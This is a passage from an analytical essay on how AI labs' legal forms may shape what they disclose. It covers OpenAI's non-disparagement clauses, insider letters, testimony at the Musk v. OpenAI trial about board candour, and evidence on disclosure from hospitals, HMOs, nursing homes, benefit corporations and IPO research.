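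Altman apologised and wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that his team had caught the problem about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed the separation letter, and Altman had signed documents in April 2023 that gave OpenAI's holding company sweeping power over former employees' equity, according to Business Insider. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* argued that the signatures suggest Altman did know. They do not prove it, because he may have signed without reading closely.

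OpenAI then dropped the non-disparagement clauses from its standard paperwork and said it was releasing former employees from existing ones, Windows Central reported.

This is some of the strongest evidence that a lab restricted what insiders could disclose, because it comes from contracts rather than memories. Legal form plausibly mattered here too. A pure nonprofit has no shares to give its employees, so it cannot threaten to take them back. It could attach the same condition to severance pay, but usually much less money would be at stake. OpenAI became able to threaten employees' equity when it became a capped-profit company, and PBCs and ordinary companies can do the same.

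Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, had used milder non-disparagement clauses. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some severance agreements had contained them, and said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

### The open letter and the court brief

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because they cover illegal acts and many AI risks were not yet regulated. California's SB 53 has since partly filled this gap. The employees asked labs to give up non-disparagement agreements, create an anonymous channel to boards and regulators, and not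 punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

According to The Decoder, the signatories came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. One of those two, Neel Nanda, had earlier worked at Anthropic. Nanda said he had no particular complaint about either employer, so his signature is not evidence against them.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees submitted a brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company, which was then planning to end the nonprofit's control. They argued that OpenAI had used its Charter and the nonprofit's control to recruit and keep staff, and that ending that control would break its promise to them. The New Yorker reported that Altman told early recruits OpenAI would remain a pure nonprofit, and that programmers took large pay cuts to join.

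If these accounts are right, employees relied on OpenAI's legal form, as buyers do in Glaeser and Shleifer's model. They accepted less money because they trusted that form, and OpenAI then changed it.

The brief argued a position, and nobody cross-examined its signatories about it. These sources also overlap, since the researcher Jacob Hilton signed both the letter and the brief and spoke to the New Yorker, and Campbell signed the brief and testified for Musk.

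Insiders have also said that OpenAI did not keep one of its public promises. In 2023 the company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to Superalignment, a new team that would work on controlling very capable AI. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told the New Yorker that it got between 1% and 2%. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said Murati told him the promise had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes a related claim that it reserved better chips for commercial work. No law required OpenAI to publish how it divided its computing power, so outsiders could not have noticed the shortfall.

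### The Musk trial

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland on April 27, 2026. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years, accused Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying its nonprofit mission. OpenAI argued that he was trying to undermine a competitor of xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk's lawyers used testimony from former insiders to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

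Murati made the most specific accusation. She testified that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had exempted a new model from review by the company's deployment safety board, an internal group (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Sutskever's memo made the same accusation, but he got it from Murati and did not check it with Kwon, whose opinion was at issue, so the memo is not independent evidence for it.

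Altman rejected testimony that he was dishonest, telling the court he considered himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

| Witness | Testimony about Altman | Reason for doubt | Reason for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | A pattern of problems with honesty, candour and resistance to oversight | Left the board when he returned | Has told the same story since 2024 |
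| Tasha McCauley | The board doubted what he told it | Left the board when he returned | Hilton also described the unapproved test in India |
| Mira Murati | He misreported a legal opinion and told people opposite things | Has founded a competing lab | Messages from 2023 in Sutskever's memo |
| Ilya Sutskever | A "consistent pattern of lying" | Relied on Murati; has founded a competing lab | Still had a stake in OpenAI, so damaging it could cost him money |
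| Shivon Zilis | ChatGPT came out without any communication with the board | Works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him | Agrees with Toner |

Sworn testimony can still be wrong. Sutskever testified that, just after the firing, the other directors were much more supportive than he was of merging OpenAI with Anthropic. The Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner publicly disputed this, so at least one of them misremembers an important decision.

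Executives may sometimes have had a reason to keep directors uninformed. OpenAI portrayed Zilis as an ally of Musk who had kept working for him from inside the company, according to California Insider (2026). She denied that passing him information had been part of her job. When a director has ties to a rival, informing the board carries a greater risk that the rival will benefit. But nothing in the testimony suggests that this is why Altman left so much out, and it would not excuse a false statement.

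David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit board could not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. He was explaining how nonprofits normally work, and he assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their facts. He estimated that Musk's side had paid him at least $300,000.

The exhibits included Brockman's private work journal, which SFist lists among several embarrassing disclosures. In November 2017, Brockman wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because it would be a lie if they adopted a benefit corporation structure three months later. The entry shows that at least one founder understood that a statement about OpenAI's legal form could mislead people. OpenAI objected that Musk had quoted the journal out of context, but Brockman wrote the entry at the time and for himself, which makes it better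 evidence than testimony nine years later.

Written records can conflict too. According to notes from the time, OpenAI director Holden Karnofsky voted against the capped-profit structure because he thought it undervalued the nonprofit, but the official minutes record an abstention. The New Yorker reported that the record was changed after a lawyer warned that his dissent might invite an investigation. OpenAI said several employees remembered him abstaining. Someone who read only the minutes would not know that a director may have opposed the new structure.

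### What the verdict decided

On May 18, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*. His claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its mission failed for the same reason. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal, and a separate antitrust question remained open.

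The jurors found that Musk had sued too late, which defeats a claim regardless of its merits. They therefore did not have to decide whether OpenAI had breached its mission or whether Altman had misled the board, and the verdict is not evidence either way about OpenAI's conduct.

The finding bears slightly on disclosure. Time limits for suing generally run from when a plaintiff knew, or should have known, about the harm, so the jurors evidently thought Musk had enough information to sue years earlier. Musk testified that suspecting a theft is different from knowing one has happened. As a co-founder with friends inside OpenAI, he could also learn much more than the public could.

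### Insiders at other labs

The evidence about other labs is thinner, and almost none of it is sworn. Google managers told the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take Google employees' names off it, objecting that it ignored relevant research. She then lost her job in December 2020. She said Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. This episode and the DeepMind researchers' later complaints about blocked papers suggest that Google sometimes restricted unwelcome research, though they do not show how often.

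Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at xAI, said in February 2025 that the company had told him to delete a post ranking its unreleased Grok 3 below some OpenAI models or lose his job. He resigned. A year later, former employees told The Verge anonymously that xAI had largely abandoned safety work. Campbell also said at the trial that xAI's approach to safety was probably worse than OpenAI's, but she had never worked at xAI.

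Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in a public letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both at the company and in himself. His resignation is a costly signal by the standard of *Decoding Intentions* and deserves some weight, but he did not accuse Anthropic of hiding anything specific.

Several people who talked with Anthropic's leaders early on came away believing that the company would not release models more capable than its competitors' best, and they felt misled when it launched Claude 3 Opus as a frontier model in 2024. These are recollections of private conversations, and nobody has produced a written promise.

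### Why more is known about OpenAI

No court has made the leaders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI answer comparable questions about what they told their boards. OpenAI has faced Musk's lawsuit, a Federal Trade Commission investigation and long negotiations with two attorneys general. In May 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) also asked OpenAI for all its documents since 2015 on directors' and officers' conflicts of interest. The committee noted that OpenAI's new board had reportedly set up an audit committee to review such conflicts but had not disclosed the details.

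Differences in exposure to lawsuits can distort comparisons between labs. Suppose that executives at each of two labs mislead their board ten times, and that each incident has a 50% chance of becoming public at the lab that faces lawsuits and a 5% chance at the other. Outsiders would hear of about five incidents at the first lab, but would have a 60% chance of hearing of none at the second.

OpenAI's legal form is one reason for the extra scrutiny. Musk could accuse it of betraying a charity because he had donated to one, and the attorneys general had authority over its restructuring because they supervise nonprofits. The House committee was also investigating how nonprofits' money reaches startups. xAI, by contrast, gave up its public-benefit status almost unnoticed. Internal information about OpenAI became public because of its nonprofit origins, but much of it came out years late, and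 it mostly concerned executives and money rather than how the models worked.

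## Evidence from other industries

There are too few AI labs with unusual legal forms to study statistically, but there are thousands of hospitals and nursing homes and hundreds of health insurers, both nonprofit and for-profit. There are also thousands of benefit corporations and many technology firms that have tried to list their shares. Researchers have used these groups to study whether nonprofits report more honestly and whether competition makes firms disclose less.

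### Hospital billing

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals a fixed fee based on the patient's diagnosis. The hospital assigns the diagnosis code itself and can earn more by choosing one that pays better, a practice known as upcoding. The term covers practices ranging from thorough record-keeping to fraud.

Silverman and Skinner (2001), in *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, studied patients with pneumonia and respiratory infections. The two are often hard to tell apart, and hospitals received about $2,000 more for treating a respiratory infection. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these patients in the most expensive category rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed nonprofit, 23 points at hospitals that stayed for-profit and 37 points at hospitals that converted to for-profit status. The study appeared in a journal in 2004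 as *Medicare upcoding and hospital ownership*.

The gap between the two stable groups fits contract-failure theory, which predicts that nonprofits behave better where their behaviour is hard to check. The converting hospitals are the closest parallel to OpenAI, because each was the same organisation before and after the change. If a hospital's location and specialty stayed the same, they can't explain why its coding changed.

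But the rise in upcoding after conversion may be a selection effect. Hospitals that had coded cautiously had more room to increase their upcoding, and they may also have been the most likely to convert, because a new owner could quickly make them more profitable.

Dafny and Dranove (2006), in *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control*, found evidence of something very similar. In 1988 Medicare changed its rules so that hospitals earned about $550 more for a typical patient if they recorded complications. A hospital that exploited this fully could add five percentage points or more to its operating margin, when typical margins were below 2%. Dafny and Dranove calculated each hospital's "room to upcode", or how much its average payment would rise if it recorded complications for every eligible patient.

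They then followed hospitals that had been independent in 1984. From 1989 to 1992, those with more room to upcode were more likely to join a for-profit hospital group. Room to upcode did not predict this before the rule change, or after 1992, when the government was cracking down on Medicare fraud. It never predicted joining a nonprofit group.

Hospitals that joined for-profit groups in those years went on to upcode more than similar hospitals that didn't. The chance to profit from upcoding therefore attracted for-profit managers, who then did more of it. If OpenAI's history is similar, the chance of large profits led it to change its legal form, and the new form then made those profits easier to pursue.

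Most of these hospitals, however, kept their owners and hired a for-profit company to run them, so upcoding could increase without a change in their legal form. Dafny and Dranove also cite a report that one for-profit chain based managers' bonuses on how many complications their hospitals recorded. Who runs an organisation and what they are paid for can evidently matter as much as its legal form.

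Two other results suggest that the nonprofit advantage is fragile. Silverman and Skinner found some evidence that nonprofits in heavily for-profit markets were almost as likely to upcode as their for-profit neighbours. Upcoding also fell significantly after 1996, following lawsuits and bad publicity. Becker, Kessler and McClellan (2004) studied a 20% random sample of older Medicare patients hospitalised between 1994 and 1998 with illnesses prone to abusive billing. They found that stronger anti-fraud enforcement lowered bills for some types of patients and hospitals without harming patients' health. This suggests that penalties for false statements, such as those in California's SB 53, could make AI labs more honest whatever their legal form.

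### Insurers that stopped publishing their scores

Upcoding concerns honesty toward a payer, while AI labs mostly decide what to tell the public. In the 1990s, American health maintenance organisations (HMOs), insurers that mainly cover care from their own network of doctors, faced a decision more like the labs'. They could send quality data, such as the share of children they had vaccinated, to an independent nonprofit, the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA). After seeing their scores, they could refuse to let NCQA publish them, much as a lab can run a hazard test and keep the result to itself.

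*Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO’s Subsequent Public Disclosure* (McCormick, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2002) tracked which insurers stopped publishing their quality scores. Of the 329 that published scores in 1997, 161 (49%) stopped the next year. Of the 292 that published in 1998, 67 (23%) did the same. Just over half of those that stopped kept sending their scores privately to the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), so the cost of collecting data cannot explain why they stopped publishing.

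The table shows how many times more likely the first group in each row was to withdraw than the second. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Published in 1997 | Published in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned against nonprofit insurers | 5.7 (2.6–12.2) | 1.3 (0.7–2.5) |
| Worst third against best third, investor-owned only | 1.5 (1.1–2.1) | 2.7 (1.1–6.6) |
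| Worst third against best third, nonprofit only | 2.2 (0.5–10.4) | 20.0 (2.8–149.8) |

McCormick and colleagues concluded that poor quality, rather than profit status, was the main reason for withdrawing. This fits the second year but not the first, when ownership, or something that goes with it, seems to have mattered a great deal. Investor-owned insurers were almost six times as likely to withdraw that year, and their worse average scores can't explain a gap that large. Even if every investor-owned insurer had been in the worst third and every nonprofit in the best, a quality effect of 1.5 to 2.2 would have made the investor-owned insurers only about twice as likely to withdraw.

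It is unclear why the difference nearly disappeared a year later. The investor-owned insurers most inclined to secrecy may already have withdrawn, leaving an unusually open group for the second comparison. Nonprofit status also did not guarantee openness that year, since nonprofits with poor scores were far more likely to withdraw than those with good ones.

This is the closest test of whether legal form affects voluntary disclosure, and it found a large effect in one year and no clear effect in the next. It also applies to only some of what AI labs disclose. An insurer's vaccination rate is of no use to a competitor, so publishing it risks little beyond embarrassment. The same is true of many hazard tests, but not of training methods.

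### Competition among insurers

*Competition and disclosure incentives* (Jin, 2005) uses the same industry to study competition. Its data cover 901 HMOs from 1991 to 1998. In those years, HMOs could apply for accreditation, which meant an inspection by NCQA with a public result. Applying cost $10,000, plus $20,000 to $90,000 in preparation. By the end of 1998, only 36% of HMOs had applied, but they covered 69% of patients.

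The number of competitors affected disclosure in Jin's study, although Grossman's theory, in its simplest form, predicts no effect. After adjusting for costs and demand, Jin found that each additional competitor in the areas an HMO served made the HMO about 10% less likely to apply at any given time. Counties with more HMOs were more likely to have at least one applicant but less likely to have every HMO apply. The first applicants also tended to be in the most crowded markets.

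Jin argues that HMOs used accreditation to stand out. The first HMO in a county to be accredited gains a selling point, but the advantage shrinks as others follow, and some do better by going without it. If AI labs behave similarly, competition will widen the differences in how much they disclose instead of pushing them all toward secrecy. That would help explain why IBM scored 95 in the 2025 transparency index while Midjourney scored 14.

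HMOs also responded to their rivals. If its rivals had applied, an HMO was somewhat more likely to apply in a market with few competitors, but less likely to apply in a crowded one. Jin's estimates put the turning point at about four competitors, though this figure is very imprecise. Anthropic's decision to publish its loss curve because OpenAI had published one resembles the behaviour of HMOs in markets with few competitors.

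For-profit HMOs made up 70% of Jin's whole sample, 71% of the observations with accreditation and 68% of those with published quality scores. HMOs that published scores were slightly but significantly less likely to be for-profit than those that did not publish in the same years. These shares are not adjusted for size or age.

Jin warns that the link between competition and disclosure is a correlation. HMOs that tend to disclose may prefer to enter markets with few rivals. AI labs would be even harder to study this way. HMOs compete county by county, so a researcher can compare markets that have many rivals with markets that have few, but the leading AI labs all compete in much the same market.

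### Nursing homes

Families usually cannot observe the care a relative gets in a nursing home, so contract-failure theory predicts that nonprofit homes will provide better care. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* summarizes a review of 82 studies of this question, which Comondore and colleagues published in the medical journal BMJ in 2009. In 40 of the studies, every statistically significant measure of quality favored nonprofit homes, and in three, every such measure favored for-profit homes. The other 39 had less consistent results.

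The reviewers combined the studies that measured the same things and found that nonprofit homes had 11% more or better-qualified staff and 9% fewer residents with pressure ulcers, which are sores from lying still too long. Nonprofits also seemed to use physical restraints less and to do better in government inspections, but chance could explain both differences.

Part of the gap may exist because some families bought cheaper care. Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues (2015), in *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes*, used the results of compulsory quality audits at all 10,168 German homes. For-profit homes did worse in five of six categories, but they charged about 10% less.

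These studies measure quality rather than disclosure, so they are useful here mainly for suggesting how large an effect to expect. If an unusual legal form raised an AI lab's transparency score by 10%, the size of the effect found in nursing homes, the average lab would gain about 4 points. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 90 labs in each group, and detecting a 4-point difference would take about 560, so a comparison of AI labs would miss an effect of this size.

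### Benefit corporations that did not report

Most US states with a benefit corporation law require these companies to publish a yearly report on the good they do. For *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), Murray looked in July 2014 for the reports of all 123 benefit corporations formed in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia by the end of 2012. Twenty-three were no longer active, and eight of the other 100 had a report.

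Murray had expected 30% to 60% of the companies to comply with the reporting duty. He thought many owners did not know about it or could not afford to meet it, since about a quarter of the companies had no website. Larger benefit corporations such as the clothing company Patagonia did report. None of the four states required companies to file the report with the government or set a specific penalty for not producing one.

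Wilburn and Wilburn (2019) had a similar result in a later and much larger study, *Benefit Corporations*. They searched the websites of 1,530 benefit corporations, and most had published no report. Some had excellent reports, but this was a selection effect, because those companies had cared about social responsibility before they adopted the form or had already held a private certification for it. Wilburn and Wilburn also note that more than half of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large listed US companies, publish reports on social responsibility. Size and public attention seem to produce more reporting than an unenforced legal duty does.

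OpenAI and Anthropic have many lawyers and are unlikely to overlook a reporting duty, so the low compliance rates do not apply to them. Their duty is also looser, because Delaware does not require them to publish their statements. Nobody has published a compliance rate for Delaware, and one would be hard to calculate. In *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026), the Grunin Center confirmed close to 7,000 benefit corporations in the United States but found no comprehensive public list for Delaware, which it expects to be one of the main hubs.

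Listed PBCs are easier to study because their charters are public. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) examined all 19 that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies. Dammann matched each with 20 ordinary Delaware companies of similar size that had been listed for as long, and read 359 charters in total.

Only four of the 19 PBCs required more than a simple majority of votes to drop PBC status or change the stated benefit. Thirteen of the other 15 required a supermajority to change other parts of their charters, so their lawyers knew how to write such a rule. PBCs whose law firms had more experience with PBCs tended to make stronger commitments.

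A study comparing 19 public benefit corporations (PBCs) with ordinary companies found no significant difference in their environmental, social and governance scores. With so few PBCs, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, and the scores measure much besides disclosure. It is still the most direct comparison available for Anthropic's legal form, and it provides no evidence that PBC status alone changes how a listed company behaves.

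### Firms that almost went public

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 raises the question of how selling shares to the public affects a lab. Comparing firms before and after they list could mislead, because firms often list just after a breakthrough, when their next results are likely to be less impressive anyway. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) uses a four-step method to avoid this problem.

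1. Include only firms that filed to go public. All of them wanted to list, so the comparison leaves out firms that preferred to stay private.
2. Record how the Nasdaq stock index moved in the two months after each filing, while the firm was looking for investors. When the market falls, more firms withdraw.
3. Compare firms that filed in the same year. A firm cannot control the market, so whether prices fell in those two months is close to a coin toss. Bernstein checked that firms that filed before a fall resembled the others in age, finances and earlier patents.
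4. Compare the patents of the lucky and unlucky firms over the next five years, and adjust for the fact that the market changed only some firms' decisions.

A hypothetical example shows the adjustment. Suppose 100 firms file before a calm spell and 90 of them list, while another 100 file before a fall and only 60 list. Later, other patents cite those of the first group 0.85 times as often as the average for their field, and those of the second group 1.00 times as often. The effect of listing is the difference in citations divided by the difference in listing rates:

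(0.85 − 1.00) / (0.90 − 0.60) = −0.5

This is the effect on firms whose decision depended on the market. Firms that would have listed in any conditions might respond differently.

The method assumes that a two-month fall in the market affects a firm's later research only by stopping the listing. Bernstein tested this by looking at market movements outside those two months, when they could no longer affect the decision. The published article reports that these movements had no effect on long-run innovation. A remaining weakness is that almost a third of the withdrawals between 1985 and 2003 came in 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2013).

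In a 2011 draft, Bernstein estimated that going public cut citations per patent by about 50%, while the number of patents stayed the same. Skilled inventors left, and those who remained did less original work. Newly listed firms partly offset this by hiring inventors and buying other companies' patents. The decline was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board, perhaps because such managers worried less about shareholders. If so, the control that Anthropic's founders kept might reduce the effects of its listing.

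Evidence from China suggests instead that delaying a listing can reduce patenting. The Chinese government has at times suspended new listings, which delayed firms that already had approval. VoxChina's *Corporate Innovation and IPO Interventions* estimates that the delayed firms would need at least 7.7 years to catch up in patent applications. Access to capital may matter more in China, or the uncertainty of waiting may itself do harm.

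Neither study measured openness. A listed firm that kept its best inventions secret would also have less impressive patents, so Bernstein's result could partly reflect less disclosure, though inventors also left, which suggests that the research itself got worse.

### Whether the method could work for AI labs

Bernstein's method needs many firms that filed to go public and a fair number that then withdrew. Only a few leading AI labs have filed. US companies can also now submit a draft prospectus confidentially, so a lab that withdrew before filing publicly might leave no public record. A study of smaller AI companies would be more practical, if enough of them file over the next decade. Researchers could count how often each company published a model's weights or a system card before and after it tried to list.

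Such a study would show the effect of listing, but not the effect of being a nonprofit or a PBC, because a falling stock market does not cause organizations to adopt those forms. The nearest equivalent would be to compare nonprofits that regulators allowed to convert with those they stopped, provided that the decisions had nothing to do with how open the nonprofits were. There might be enough such cases among hospitals, but there are not enough among AI labs.

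### How AI labs differ from hospitals

Hospitals sell a familiar service under common rules, so an auditor can often tell whether a billing code was justified by comparing it with the patient's records. An AI lab, by contrast, chooses which abilities to test and how, and there may be no accepted standard for judging the result.

Hospital managers also have no public-spirited reason to misreport a diagnosis. Accurate billing does the public some good, so b in the worked example is positive, and a weaker profit motive should always mean more honesty. For AI labs that think publishing does harm, b is negative and the prediction reverses.

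The hospital results therefore apply best to framing, since exaggerating a model's abilities resembles exaggerating a patient's illness. They support the prediction that labs with a weaker profit motive will exaggerate less, at least until competition or a need for money reduces the difference. They are not evidence that such labs will reveal more about how they build their models.
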